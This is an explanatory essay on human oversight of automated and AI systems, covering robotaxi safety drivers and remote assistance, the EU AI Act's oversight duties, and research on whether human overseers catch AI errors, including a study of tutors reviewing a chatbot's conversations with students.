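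Visual Expert, a site on human factors in legal cases, argues that the NTSB's conclusion about the cause contradicts its own analysis of how badly people supervise automation. The two are compatible, because a person can do something wrong that their employer should have foreseen. But the order in which the NTSB lists the causes is misleading. Bruce Landsberg, the board's vice chairman, wrote in a separate statement that the crash was "predictable and avoidable", and it was predictable mainly because the job required a person to supervise automation.

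Uber's later changes support this. When testing resumed in December 2018, the company put two people in each car, limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift, and installed a camera system that chimed when the driver looked away for several seconds. It also removed the braking delay and kept Volvo's emergency braking on. In Uber's simulation of the crash, its newer software identified Herzberg as a pedestrian and started braking more than four seconds before the original impact.

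### Seventy people and 3,000 cars

Many robotaxis now have no driver. The worldwide fleet reached about 8,000 vehicles in 2025, according to International Energy Agency figures in *Driverless taxis still need workers, and that may shape robotaxi economics* (Salvador, 2026). In October 2026, Waymo's robotaxis were driving seven times as many miles a week in the United States as Tesla's, according to *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* (Lambert, 2026).

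Some companies still start with a person on board. When Tesla opened its service in Austin in June 2025, an employee sat in the front passenger seat, and in January 2026 it began running some cars without one. Like Vasquez, these monitors must stay alert for long periods. They can stop the car but have no steering wheel or pedals, so they fit Elish's description more closely than Vasquez did.

With remote assistance, the car drives itself until its software can't resolve a situation. It then sends a question to a person in an office, who looks at the camera images and answers. Waymo told US Senator Edward Markey that about 70 of these agents were on duty at any time for some 3,000 cars. They advise the software but do not steer. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that half of the agents are in the Philippines and the rest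 are in Arizona and Michigan. The American agents include a team that handles collisions and deals with the police.

Waymo has 70 agents for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. Cruise reported one for every 15 to 20 in 2023. Markey wrote to seven companies, and all of them refused to disclose how often people intervene. But if each Waymo agent helps one car at a time, at most 2.3 per cent of its cars can be getting help at once.

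This works as long as the cars need help at different times. Suppose each request takes 30 seconds to answer, so 70 agents can handle 140 a minute. If 1,000 cars send requests at once, the last will wait about seven minutes. Something similar happened in San Francisco in December 2025, when a power cut put out the traffic lights. Waymo's cars could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but some requested confirmation first. The company said the surge of requests caused delays and added to the congestion.

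Markey's investigation found large differences between companies in response times and required qualifications, according to Carrier Management (2026). Each company sets its own limit for how much connection delay is unsafe. According to a summary by the Witherite Law Group, an injury law firm with an interest in the subject, a substantial share of Waymo's agents have no American driving licence. Agents need to know the local traffic rules if they have to tell a car whether it may pass a stopped bus, although they might not need a licence because they don't steer.

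Markey asked the federal road safety regulator to investigate, and announced a bill that would set standards for where agents work, their qualifications, connection delays and what companies must report. His office's outline of the bill doesn't mention how many cars an agent may cover, how long a shift may last or whether agents can take time over a difficult question. These conditions would have mattered most in Vasquez's job, and they are likely to affect the agents' answers too.

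Removing the driver has also created work that is less visible. In *Cleaning Up Poop* (Reist, 2026), a Waymo depot worker describes cleaning human faeces out of the cars. A taxi driver would normally notice a passenger in trouble, or wake one who had fallen asleep. *Robotaxi riders are falling asleep, sparking frantic 911 calls* (The Star, 2026) reports that a Los Angeles passenger woke to find firefighters opening the door. Firefighters now do a small part of the driver's job, although they had no say in the design.

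### When the car does not ask

Answering questions is probably a better job than constant watching. Each request gives the agent something to do, so they don't have to stay alert for hours while nothing happens. They also practise the skill they need many times a day, which addresses one of Bainbridge's worries about people who only monitor. But the agent hasn't seen how the situation developed before the request arrived. If the software only accepts answers to its own question, the agent again has only the two buttons and may be unable to report a more important problem.

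The greater weakness is that the software has to recognise that it needs help. Let $d$ be the share of difficult situations in which the car asks for help, and $q$ the chance that an agent then answers correctly and in time. The share that goes wrong is

$$1 - dq.$$

Suppose the car requests help in 95 per cent of difficult situations and agents deal properly with 98 per cent of requests. About 6.9 per cent of the situations then go wrong. Halving the agents' failures, so that $q$ rises to 99 per cent, lowers this only to about 6 per cent. If $q$ stayed at 98 per cent but the car requested help in 98 per cent of difficult situations, the figure would fall to about 4 per cent. Better training and faster connections improve $q$, but they make no difference when the car doesn't send a request.

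At Tempe, the software did not detect an emergency until 1.2 seconds before impact. A remote agent alerted at that point would have had no time to look at the camera view, let alone respond. An attentive person in the car could have acted earlier because they didn't need to wait for an alert. Replacing safety drivers with remote agents therefore removes the one useful part of a bad job, which was the chance to act before the software detected an emergency.

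*Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* (Miller, 2026) reports that Waymo issued the recall in June 2026 after several of its cars had driven past ramp closures into construction sites. Presumably, the cars had not identified the closures as a reason to stop and request human help. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) describes other situations the cars had no set response for as the company expanded to 15 American cities.

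This doesn't mean Waymo should put people back behind the wheel. Waymo researchers compared 56.7 million miles of its driverless trips with human driving in the same cities, and found that the driverless cars had 92 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. The company has an interest in the result, but a reduction that large is hard to explain away. A bored safety driver might add little to such a system, and would still take the blame when something went wrong.

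Emergencies that develop in seconds need an automatic backup, as Bainbridge argued. Volvo's emergency braking might have saved Herzberg because it did not depend on Uber's classification of her. People are more useful when there are minutes or days to act. An agent who gets three help requests about the same closed ramp should be able to warn every car in the area. Companies could also have agents review a sample of trips without help requests, which is the only way to learn from their own staff how often the car should have sent one.

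## Article 14 of the EU AI Act: human oversight as a legal duty

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, requires human oversight of AI systems that it classes as high-risk, although its rules on overseers don't apply yet. The law is much broader than Senator Markey's proposed standards, which would cover only the people who help driverless cars. According to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), high-risk systems include those used in critical areas of education, public administration, hiring, credit scoring and medicine.

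The Act divides the duties between the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. For example, a city might buy an AI system from a software company to check housing benefit claims. The company is the provider and the city is the deployer. Each month the system compares every claimant's income with the limit and proposes to stop some payments, and a caseworker oversees it.

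### What the provider must build in

The current text of the European Commission's *Article 14* has five paragraphs. Paragraph 1 requires providers to design high-risk systems, including their interfaces, so that people can effectively oversee them in use. Under paragraph 2, oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, including risks from misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee.

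Paragraph 3 requires oversight measures proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and setting. The provider can build these measures into the system or specify what the deployer must do. For example, the software company could program a two-week delay before any payment stops, or instruct the city to phone each claimant first.

Paragraph 4 lists what the system must enable overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate".

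| Overseers must be able to | In the benefits office |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | The caseworker knows that the system handles irregular wages badly, and can see when it proposes twice as many stops as usual |
| Remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output | The caseworker knows that a confident recommendation may still be wrong |
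| Interpret the output correctly | The caseworker knows whether "risk 0.8" means an 80 per cent chance of overpayment or only a high rank among claimants |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | The caseworker can restore a payment |
| Intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state | The caseworker can halt the system's decisions without halting the payments |

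A factory robot is usually safe when it stands still. But if a benefits system stopped paying everyone, it would do more harm than most of its errors do, so its safe state is probably to keep paying last month's amounts. Someone has to work out what the safe state is before anyone uses the stop button.

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) calls paragraph 4 of Article 14 a "loose collection of items". The requirement for a stop button is very concrete, while the requirement to understand the system's limits is open to many interpretations. Automation bias is the only psychological problem on the list, although exhaustion and poor motivation can also ruin oversight. The list also omits understanding the system's input. This is a serious gap in a benefits office, where a wrong payroll record can lead to a wrong decision even if the software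 works perfectly.

Paragraph 5 covers remote biometric identification, such as a camera system that compares faces in a crowd with a watch list. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. Separate checks matter because a second checker who knows the first one's answer may well repeat the mistake, as nuclear analysts assume. But the rule doesn't apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. A false match there can lead to an arrest or a refusal at the border, so the exception may remove the second check where people need it most.

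### What the deployer must provide

The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the deployer's duties. The city must assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority, "as well as the necessary support". It must monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If the city has reason to think that normal use presents a risk, it must suspend the system and tell the provider and the authorities. It must also tell claimants that it uses such a system to make decisions about them.

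Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 limits how many cases an overseer may handle or how long a shift may last. A court could decide that "support" includes enough time, but Article 26 also leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. Uber gave its safety drivers weeks of training and full authority to brake, so it might have met much of this standard in 2018.

Employers must inform workers and their representatives before subjecting them to a high-risk system at work. The data agreements that Norwegian metalworkers won in 1975 went further, because they also gave workers' representatives access to the documentation. The duty to inform might not cover the caseworker, since the system makes decisions about claimants. National law can give workers a larger say.

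### The new dates and the missing standard

These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because the technical standards and national authorities were behind schedule. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for stand-alone systems. These include systems used in biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas. The date for high-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, is 2 August 2028. Aircraft and, since the Omnibus, machinery come under their own safety laws, and the Commission has to incorporate the Act's requirements into those laws.

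A company that lawfully sells the first copy of a hiring system before December 2027 can keep selling it without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. Most AI products change often, so this exemption may not last long, but it gives companies a reason not to change old designs.

The Omnibus also weakened the Act's general duty on AI literacy. Organisations previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, but now they have to take measures to support such knowledge, without guaranteeing any particular level. Overseers of high-risk systems must still be competent.

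A provider that follows an official European standard can presume that it complies with the matching part of the Act. CEN and CENELEC, the European standards organisations, agreed in October 2025 to speed up the most delayed drafts and have the key standards ready by the end of 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). The first to appear, EN 18286, covers quality management (CEN-CENELEC, *EN 18286 in the Spotlight*, 2026) and came into force on 14 October 2026 (Digital Policy Alert).

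The standard on human oversight is further behind. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the German edition of the draft, came out in August and was open for public comment until 7 October. Its contents list includes topics that Article 14 leaves out, such as how quickly an overseer must react, what to do when nobody can intervene in real time, overload, and tests for automation bias. It also lists a clause on keeping the reviewers of biometric matches independent. But DIN describes the draft as mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market, so it may have little effect on staffing in a benefits office. In the meantime, Spain's AI agency, AESIA, has published its own guideline on Article 14.

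Much will depend on what the final standard accepts as proof of compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* describes a range from simple checklists to expensive trials with real overseers. A trial is needed to show whether caseworkers press an override button when they should, because a checklist can only confirm that the button exists.

### Is the overseer a safety component?

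The Omnibus defines a "safety component" as a part of a product or AI system that fulfils a safety function, or whose failure endangers people or property. A component has a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to health and safety. Article 14 gives human oversight almost exactly this purpose. The overseer isn't legally a safety component, because the definition helps determine which AI systems are high-risk, but in practice the job is much the same. Overseers deal in particular with risks that "persist despite the application of other requirements", which sounds rather like the leftover design that ergonomists warn against.

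The law does treat overseers better than components in two respects. Article 14 requires the provider to make the system understandable to them, whereas Boeing gave pilots two switches without an explanation. Overseers must also be able to decide not to use the system at all.

An engineer who relied on a valve would want to know how often it sticks, but Article 14 does not require anyone to measure how often overseers miss errors or overturn correct decisions. Like Boeing's safety assessment, the article could let a provider rely on a human response that nobody has tested. The draft standard's clause on automation bias might correct this, depending on how demanding the tests are.

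### Green's objection

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022), a public policy professor at the University of Michigan, examined 41 human oversight policies from around the world and found two flaws. The policies assume that people can oversee algorithms effectively, although the evidence suggests that they can't. And because officials trust the oversight, they approve algorithms that they would otherwise have rejected. When one of these algorithms causes harm, the agency and the company that sold it can blame the overseer.

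The second flaw depends on the first, because the city would be right to feel safer with caseworkers there if they caught most of the system's errors. So Green's case rests mainly on the evidence about what people can do, and partly on their working conditions. The Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) reports a 2025 interview about bans on Gmail accounts, in which he pointed out that overseers have many cases to review on a tight schedule.

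Green instead proposes institutional oversight, which has two stages. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm at all, and show empirical support for any human oversight it proposes. The public would then review the justification through a democratic process, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only if the public approved. In the example, the city would test the system with its own caseworkers before buying it, publish the results and put them to a council vote.

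Green's scheme places the burden of proof much better than Article 14 does. It is less convincing as a protection for unpopular minorities, since a council may approve a system whose errors fall on a few hundred poor tenants. The evidence would also go out of date whenever the company updated the software. Green designed the scheme for governments, so it isn't clear who would vote on a bank's credit scoring.

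### "Human in the loop" as a slogan

*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar complaint about the phrase "human in the loop". It compares the phrase's use to greenwashing, arguing that companies and commentators mention a human to make a system sound safe without explaining what the person does or whether it helps.

Part of their argument is about the metaphor of a "human in the loop". In early work on remotely operated robots, information came back from the sensors and instructions went out to the motors, and a person could be part of that loop. A system that scores loan applications has no such loop, because its decision doesn't normally go back to where the information came from. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces the phrase to aviation, where the human prevents harm, to autonomous weapons, where the human authorises an attack, and to machine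 learning, where people's responses help to train the system. Someone who hears that a benefits system has a human in the loop could reasonably imagine any of these roles.

European data protection law gives organisations a reason to be vague about the human's role. Some of its rights apply only to decisions based "solely on automated processing", so adding a nominal human may take those rights away from the claimant. The EU's highest court has narrowed this gap by ruling, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision (Baum and Laux, 2026, *Constitutive vs. Corrective*).

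Wilson and colleagues advise readers to ask what effect the human is supposed to have and whether anyone has evidence of it. If the human has no evident effect on decisions, they regard the phrase as probable humanwashing. The question is useful but slightly unfair as a test, because an overseer who rarely overrides a very reliable system may be inattentive or may be doing the job properly. The override rate alone can't distinguish the two, but planting known errors among the real cases can show whether the overseer catches them.

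### Do people correct the machine?

The best-known summary of the evidence is a 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro and two colleagues at MIT. They combined 106 experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023, that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The losses were in decision-making tasks, while content-creation tasks tended to show gains. The combination beat both when the person was better than the AI, but adding a person made the results worse when the AI was better.

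Wilson and colleagues' inference that better models may lead to poorer outcomes doesn't follow, because the comparison is always between the pair and whichever of the two is better alone. If a caseworker is right 80 per cent of the time, a system 75 per cent and the pair 83 per cent, the pair is three points better than the caseworker alone. If a new system is right 95 per cent of the time and the pair 90 per cent, the pair is five points worse than the system alone, but claimants still get better decisions than from the first pair.

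The pattern is easier to understand once we count the correct decisions that a reviewer overturns as well as the errors they catch. Let $e$ be the share of the system's decisions that are wrong, $c$ the share of those errors that the reviewer corrects, and $f$ the share of correct decisions that the reviewer wrongly overturns. The error rate after review is

$$e(1-c) + (1-e)f.$$

Take a caseworker who corrects 40 per cent of wrongly proposed stops and overturns 2 per cent of correct ones. These are the results for 1,000 proposed stops:

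| Wrong before review | Still wrong after review | Correct but overturned | Total wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 120 | 16 | 136 |
| 50 | 30 | 19 | 49 |
| 10 | 6 | 20 | 26 |

The caseworker's review greatly reduces the poor system's errors, barely changes the middling system's, and more than doubles the good system's. With these figures, review reduces errors only if the system gets more than about 4.8 per cent of its decisions wrong.

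But errors aren't equally bad. In the last row, the caseworker saves four people from wrongly losing their benefit and lets 20 others keep a payment they weren't entitled to. The city might well think that worthwhile, because a tenant can lose a home and the city can usually recover the money. Many experiments measure average accuracy, which doesn't account for this difference in harm.

Green's claim that people can't do the job should also be checked against evidence from real workplaces. Sterz and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova of child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who use a computer-generated risk score to help decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. A technical fault had given some cases the wrong score. The workers followed the recommendation less often in those cases, even when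 overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They had other information about the family, which probably helped them notice the errors. The study covers one agency and one kind of fault, but the workers were doing their ordinary jobs and did not know that anyone would later study the errors.

Two experiments from 2025 are less encouraging. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, at the European Commission's research centre, had 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from an AI system. The professionals were as likely to follow a system that discriminated as one that was fair, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. In later interviews, professionals put their company's interests ahead of fairness. They would have struggled to do better, because discrimination is a pattern across many decisions and each recommendation may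 look reasonable by itself.

In the other experiment, Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose, with optional advice from ChatGPT. All of the doctors had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. For half of them, the researchers put deliberate errors into the advice on three cases. These doctors scored 73 per cent on average, compared with 85 per cent for the others. They would presumably have done much worse if they had copied every error, so they seem to have caught a good many. But the errors still lowered their scores, even though their course was far longer than the training most overseers will get. Xie and Cullen (2025), in *Beyond Procedural Compliance*, argue that laws rely on people being able to oversee AI but provide no way to develop that ability, and they want schools and professional courses to teach it.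 Their argument is theoretical, and this trial suggests that teaching people about the problem is only part of the answer.

These results suggest that people can correct machines when they know something relevant that the system doesn't. They seem to do much worse when they have only the system's answer and a general warning to be careful. Article 14's requirement to "remain aware" of automation bias amounts to such a warning.

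### Gates and switches

Several researchers have replied to such criticism by trying to specify what real oversight would require. Baum and Laux start by calling a person in the loop a gate, because nothing gets through without that person, and a person on the loop a switch, because the process runs unless someone in that role changes it. A compulsory signature is therefore a gate even if the person signs without reading.

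Suppose the benefits office's system proposes stopping 60 claimants' payments a day, and the caseworker is ill for two days with nobody to cover. With a gate, no payment stops until someone confirms it, so 120 claimants keep their money a little longer. With a switch, payments stop unless someone objects in time, so those claimants lose their money without any review. For new applications, though, a gate would leave people with no money until the caseworker came back. The city should therefore choose the default according to who suffers from a delay.

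Putting a person in or on the loop does not guarantee that they pay attention. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns that people in the loop start to rubber-stamp decisions when the volume is high, and that people on the loop become less vigilant over time.

Baum and Laux also distinguish three times when someone on the loop can act. The caseworker can watch decisions as they happen, or review a week's log and correct the system's future behaviour. The city can also set limits in advance, such as forbidding the system to propose a stop based on a single month's income. Baum and Laux think such limits may still work for AI agents that act too fast for anyone to watch. But limits cover only what somebody thought of, so the city would have to keep revising them based on what the log shows.

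Baum and Laux treat legal oversight as a form of being on the loop, with the added requirement that the person is prepared and able to intervene effectively. The two-person check on biometric matches doesn't fit this easily, since it is a gate by their own definition. One person can also have both roles. For example, a caseworker may have to confirm every stop and also notice when the whole system is going wrong, and confirming stops can easily take up the whole day. Baum and Laux want designers to deal with this conflict explicitly.

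### Four conditions at one desk

According to Sterz and colleagues, effective oversight takes four things: causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. An overseer who lacks any of them is not effective, and one who has them all is.

A hospital cleaner gets her wages on the first of every month. The first of November is a Sunday, so the hospital pays her on Friday 30 October. The system counts two months' wages in October, finds her income over the limit and proposes to stop her housing benefit.

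**Causal power** means that the overseer can make a real difference to the outcome. The caseworker has an override button. If a supervisor must approve each override, and approval takes ten days when the cleaner's rent is due in three, the button comes close to what Sterz and colleagues call a pseudo-option, which only seems to influence the result.

**Epistemic access** means knowing enough about the situation to see the risk and what would prevent it. The screen shows "income above limit", which is true for October, but the caseworker needs the dates of the two payments. The caseworker also needs time to check. Sixty cases in a seven-hour day allow seven minutes each, but getting payslips and phoning a claimant takes about 20. Spending three minutes on every case would leave four hours, enough for 12 full checks.

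**Self-control** means being able to choose a course of action and carry it through, which includes staying attentive. By the fiftieth case marked "income above limit", a normal person may no longer take in the words. If a job is so dull that people can't help drifting off, Sterz and colleagues count that as a failure of this condition, not a weakness of character.

**Fitting intentions** means wanting to reduce the risk. Even for a conscientious caseworker, agreeing with the system is easier if the city requires a written report for every override and none for an approval. A savings target would make this worse. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) suggests that a satisfying job could make good intentions more likely.

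The caseworker needs all four, so improving one of them may achieve nothing. A clearer screen won't help the cleaner if the override arrives a week after the rent is due. The city could let caseworkers restore payments immediately, show them the payment dates, and ask for a short reason on a random sample of approvals as well as overrides. It could also have software choose which cases get the 12 full checks, as Sterz and colleagues also suggest. Two or three of the 12 should be chosen at random, because the software can only look for problems that somebody already knows about.

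Articles 14 and 26 cover the first two conditions fairly well and self-control only in part. Sterz and colleagues find little in the law on fitting intentions, apart from penalties that encourage organisations to comply. Such a penalty would fall on the city and wouldn't change what the caseworker gains by agreeing with the system.

Sterz and colleagues add that the first three conditions are also required for moral responsibility. A caseworker who doesn't meet them is not to blame for the cleaner's lost benefit, even if their name is on the decision. Checking for these conditions is therefore a way to recognise a moral crumple zone before anyone gets hurt. There is some sign that people feel this too. In the experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants who had no meaningful choice felt that they knew less and had contributed less to causing a drone crash than those who had a choice.

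The definition's weak point is the word "sufficient". An overseer needs sufficient power and sufficient knowledge, and Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave the amount to the context. That is reasonable for a general definition, but a city could meet all four conditions and still have caseworkers who make the decisions worse, which it would discover only by looking at the results.

### More than one overseer

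In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define effectiveness by results, as a reduction in the likelihood and severity of harm. Their framework came out of a 2025 seminar at Dagstuhl, a computer science centre in Germany. The paper's 20 authors include Laux, as well as Baum and Markus Langer, who also wrote the 2024 paper with Sterz, so its agreement with the other two papers isn't independent support for them.

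They distinguish three levels of success. The lowest is handover, where a person takes over when the system fails or reaches its limits. The next is error detection, where the person recognises bad output and overrides it. The highest is synergy, where the person and the system together do better than either would alone. Vaccaro's main comparison tested for synergy, so failing it doesn't show that the overseers caught no errors. A city that wants protection against serious mistakes may be content with error detection, but it would still have to count the correct decisions that its caseworkers overturn.

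The framework also divides oversight among several people. Real-time overseers handle single outputs, systemic overseers look for patterns and get the system changed, and compliance overseers enforce the law and the contract. This division suits the cleaner's case much better than Article 14's list, which mostly covers what one person can do at a screen. A caseworker can fix the cleaner's own case, while an analyst who sees proposed stops jump in every month with an early payday can have the company correct the date rule. That correction helps every claimant in the same position, including those whose cases got only three minutes. If the company is slow, a compliance officer can hold it to its contract.

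Gaube and colleagues don't yet have evidence that organisations which follow the framework do less harm. A benefits office could collect some with fairly little effort. Article 26 already requires it to keep the system's logs for six months, and it could compare them with successful appeals to see which payments caseworkers had wrongly allowed the system to stop. This comparison would miss claimants who never appealed, so the office would also need to re-examine a random sample of the payments it stopped.

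## University tutors overseeing an AI assistant: oversight as a job

Most studies of how people oversee AI are short laboratory experiments, which can't show what the work is like when someone has to do it every week. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight tutors on a statistics course for computer science students at a German university. For a three-month lecture period, the tutors oversaw a chatbot that helped 159 students with their weekly exercises.

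The tutors still taught classes and marked exercises. They also had to read anonymised conversations between students and the chatbot, look for anything it should have done differently, and comment on at least five a week. They were on the loop, because the chatbot answered students without waiting for a tutor.

One researcher sat in on the tutors' twelve weekly meetings without joining the discussion. The tutors also filled in four questionnaires and attended workshops after six and twelve weeks, where they described their experiences and sorted them into themes. After the first workshop, the researchers designed six changes and introduced them in week nine. None of the researchers taught the course, so the tutors could complain fairly freely.

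Eight people are too few for statistical tests, and they had only about three weeks with the new interface. All six changes were introduced at the same time, and there was no comparison group. The study therefore provides much better evidence of what bothered these tutors than of how much any one change helped.

### What makes oversight a good job?

Work design is the content and organisation of a person's tasks, relationships and responsibilities at work. Faas and colleagues assessed the tutors' work using the SMART model of work design, which the work psychologists Sharon Parker and Caroline Knight published in 2024. The model condenses decades of research into five characteristics of work that affect workers' motivation and satisfaction. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, applied the model to oversight and derived twelve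 points for designers to consider.

| Characteristic | What it means for the worker | What designers of an oversight interface should consider |
|---|---|---|
| Stimulating | Using different skills on problems worth solving | Variety of skills, and a meaningful contribution |
| Mastery | Knowing what the task is and how well one is doing it | Understanding of the AI, understanding of the overseer's role, and feedback |
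| Autonomous | Having control over the work | Choice of when to work, and choice of method |
| Relational | Having contact with others and being of use to them | Relationships with other overseers, with the people affected, and with the AI |
| Tolerable | Being able to cope with the demands | Overload, and confusion between the overseer's tasks and the AI's |

The twelve points came partly from four workshops in which people tried out an oversight task and then designed an interface for it on paper, much as the UTOPIA typographers had worked with mock-ups. All 12 participants had marking experience, half in computer science and half in psychology. They had 20 minutes to check an AI system's marks for two exercises with 41 answers each, or less than 15 seconds per answer.

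Most of the tutors started by marking the answers again and comparing the results. They soon found this hopeless, and some felt useless or bored. One tutor looked for undeserved points, which seemed efficient, but felt bad about taking them away from students. Another tried to make sure that the AI's mistakes didn't cause students to fail, and enjoyed the task more.

This difference affects which mistakes get caught, as well as morale. An overseer who checks only the tests just below the pass mark will find cases where the AI was too strict, but never a student who passed by mistake. A university might accept that, but it should decide deliberately, not based on which kind of checking feels nicer.

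The participants asked for ways to sort and filter the answers, information about how confident the AI was, and reminders to stop after a certain time. One group designed a "Board of Shame" where tutors could share funny or creative answers. Another added a penguin that danced or smiled when a good answer appeared. Some wanted to discuss marks with the AI as if it were a colleague, but the researchers warned that this could make overseers rely on it too much.

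Two groups left out the button for accepting each mark and kept only the one for finishing the whole task. They had noticed that deciding on every answer would draw them back into marking everything. An "approve" button beside every item can leave the overseer no time to think about where errors are likely, even though it may look like thorough oversight.

### Six changes in week nine

In the first workshop, the tutors on the statistics course had few complaints about their freedom or workload. They disliked the repetition, doubted that their comments had any effect, and felt cut off from the students. One said the task was time-consuming "for the wrong reasons". Another described commenting on the assistant's bad behaviour as "a dopamine hit", and a few liked what they learned from reading the conversations.

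Five of the researchers' six changes added features to the interface. The sixth changed the assistant, using the comments the tutors had written so far.

| Change | What it did | How the tutors responded |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation filter | Let tutors select conversations by features such as length | Seven of the eight valued the choice, though the work still felt repetitive |
| Peer sharing | Let tutors post a conversation, with a comment, for the others to see | It gave them a sense of community |
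| Feedback inbox | Showed tutors comments on their own reviews | Useful, but they wanted it more often and sooner |
| Save for later | Let tutors set a conversation aside | They had little need for it, though one used it to collect cases to discuss in person |
| Student messaging | Let tutors write to the student, who could not reply | It allowed more direct corrections but created little contact |
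| New instructions for the assistant | Made its explanations shorter and its hints less revealing | They liked seeing a result, and wanted such changes to continue |

Some tutors were already passing anonymised conversations around in private channels before peer sharing existed, so the researchers were partly making an existing practice official. One tutor also used student messaging to report the assistant's errors in particular messages, because the normal form only allowed comments on a whole conversation. Designers can easily learn what an interface lacks from such workarounds.

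### Why the ratings and the comments disagree

After the changes, ratings of mastery rose for seven tutors and stayed the same for the eighth. But in the second workshop all eight still worried about whether their comments made a difference.

The wording of the questionnaire probably explains much of this. It measured mastery with three statements: that the task provides information about one's performance, that others in the team give feedback, and that the goals are clear. A tutor who received a few comments in the new inbox could truthfully give higher ratings for feedback. No statement was about whether the tutor's work had changed the assistant.

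The relational ratings are more puzzling. The tutors praised peer sharing, yet all but one rated the task as relational as before or less so. Faas and colleagues suggest that the new feature made the tutors notice how little contact the task provided. That is possible, but the questionnaire's wording is again a simpler explanation. One of its two relational statements was about getting to know others, and the tutors already met every week. The other was that the results of the task significantly affect other people's lives, which the tutors doubted. Peer sharing could make the work more sociable without raising either rating much.

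Ratings of how stimulating the task was became more spread out, which suggests the changes helped some tutors and not others. Tutors also found the task slightly less tolerable, though this may have been because they were students themselves and it was the end of term.

### One update in three months

The tutors had good reason to doubt their influence. The assistant could have taken their comments into account continuously, but the lecturer first wanted to check how good the comments were and how they might change its behaviour, so they led to only one update during the whole lecture period. Faas and colleagues conclude that the missing sense of impact "is not an interface problem but an oversight problem". The tutors lacked most of the causal power that effective oversight requires.

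This seems right about the main point, because an interface can't truthfully show an effect that doesn't exist. A counter of comments submitted might have cheered the tutors up, but it would have misled them. From week nine, their comments did have an effect, and the interface could have shown each tutor which of the assistant's new instructions came from their suggestions. Even before then, the course could have run old questions through a revised version of the assistant and shown tutors both the original and revised answers. This would have been compatible with the lecturer's caution, because no student would have seen the revised answers.

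The tutors also didn't know what they were aiming for. One tutor noticed that they had treated something as a problem in one conversation and "the opposite" as a problem in another. If the assistant gives a stuck student a hint that nearly solves the exercise, one tutor may call it kind and another may call it cheating. Settling the matter by vote is also a choice, and someone has to be responsible for it. Faas and colleagues point out that an interface can display such disagreements and help people discuss them, but the teaching team has to decide what the assistant should do.

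This case is mixed on the four questions about treating people as components. The researchers described the tutors by what the tutors found worthwhile, and the task did not depend on a fixed response. The tutors' complaints shaped the new interface, but they had no say in whether the course would act on their comments. Their job also looks like what was left over after the assistant took on some of the work of helping students, the part of tutoring they cared about most, while they read the transcripts.

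### Would a better job catch more errors?

Faas and colleagues did not measure whether the tutors found more of the assistant's errors after the changes. They argue that a badly designed job is itself a way for oversight to fail. This is plausible, since one tutor reached the point of not wanting to read the conversations any more, but the study can't confirm it. The number of errors that overseers catch depends on two things:

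$$\text{errors caught} = \text{errors in the conversations read} \times \text{share noticed}.$$

A more interesting job may well raise the share noticed. But a filter also changes which conversations people read, which can raise or lower that share.

Suppose students have 200 conversations a week, ten of which contain a serious error, and the tutors read 40. A random 40 will contain two of the errors on average, and bored tutors who notice half of them will catch one. Now suppose the tutors choose the 40 conversations that interest them most, and notice 80 per cent of the errors because they are paying attention. If those conversations contain five errors, the tutors will catch four on average. If they contain only one, the tutors will catch 0.8 on average, slightly fewer than with the random sample, even though they are reading more carefully.

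The second case is a danger because a conversation in which the assistant calmly teaches the wrong formula may look dull. The teaching team could estimate how many errors the filter misses by choosing two of each tutor's five conversations at random, as with the caseworker's full checks. It would first have to agree on what counts as an error, which it had not done.

Several tutors liked learning from the way the assistant answered, but Faas and colleagues warn that a tutor who learns from it may come to judge by its standards. The tutor would then be less likely to notice the assistant's mistakes. Nuclear analysts try to estimate this sort of dependence.

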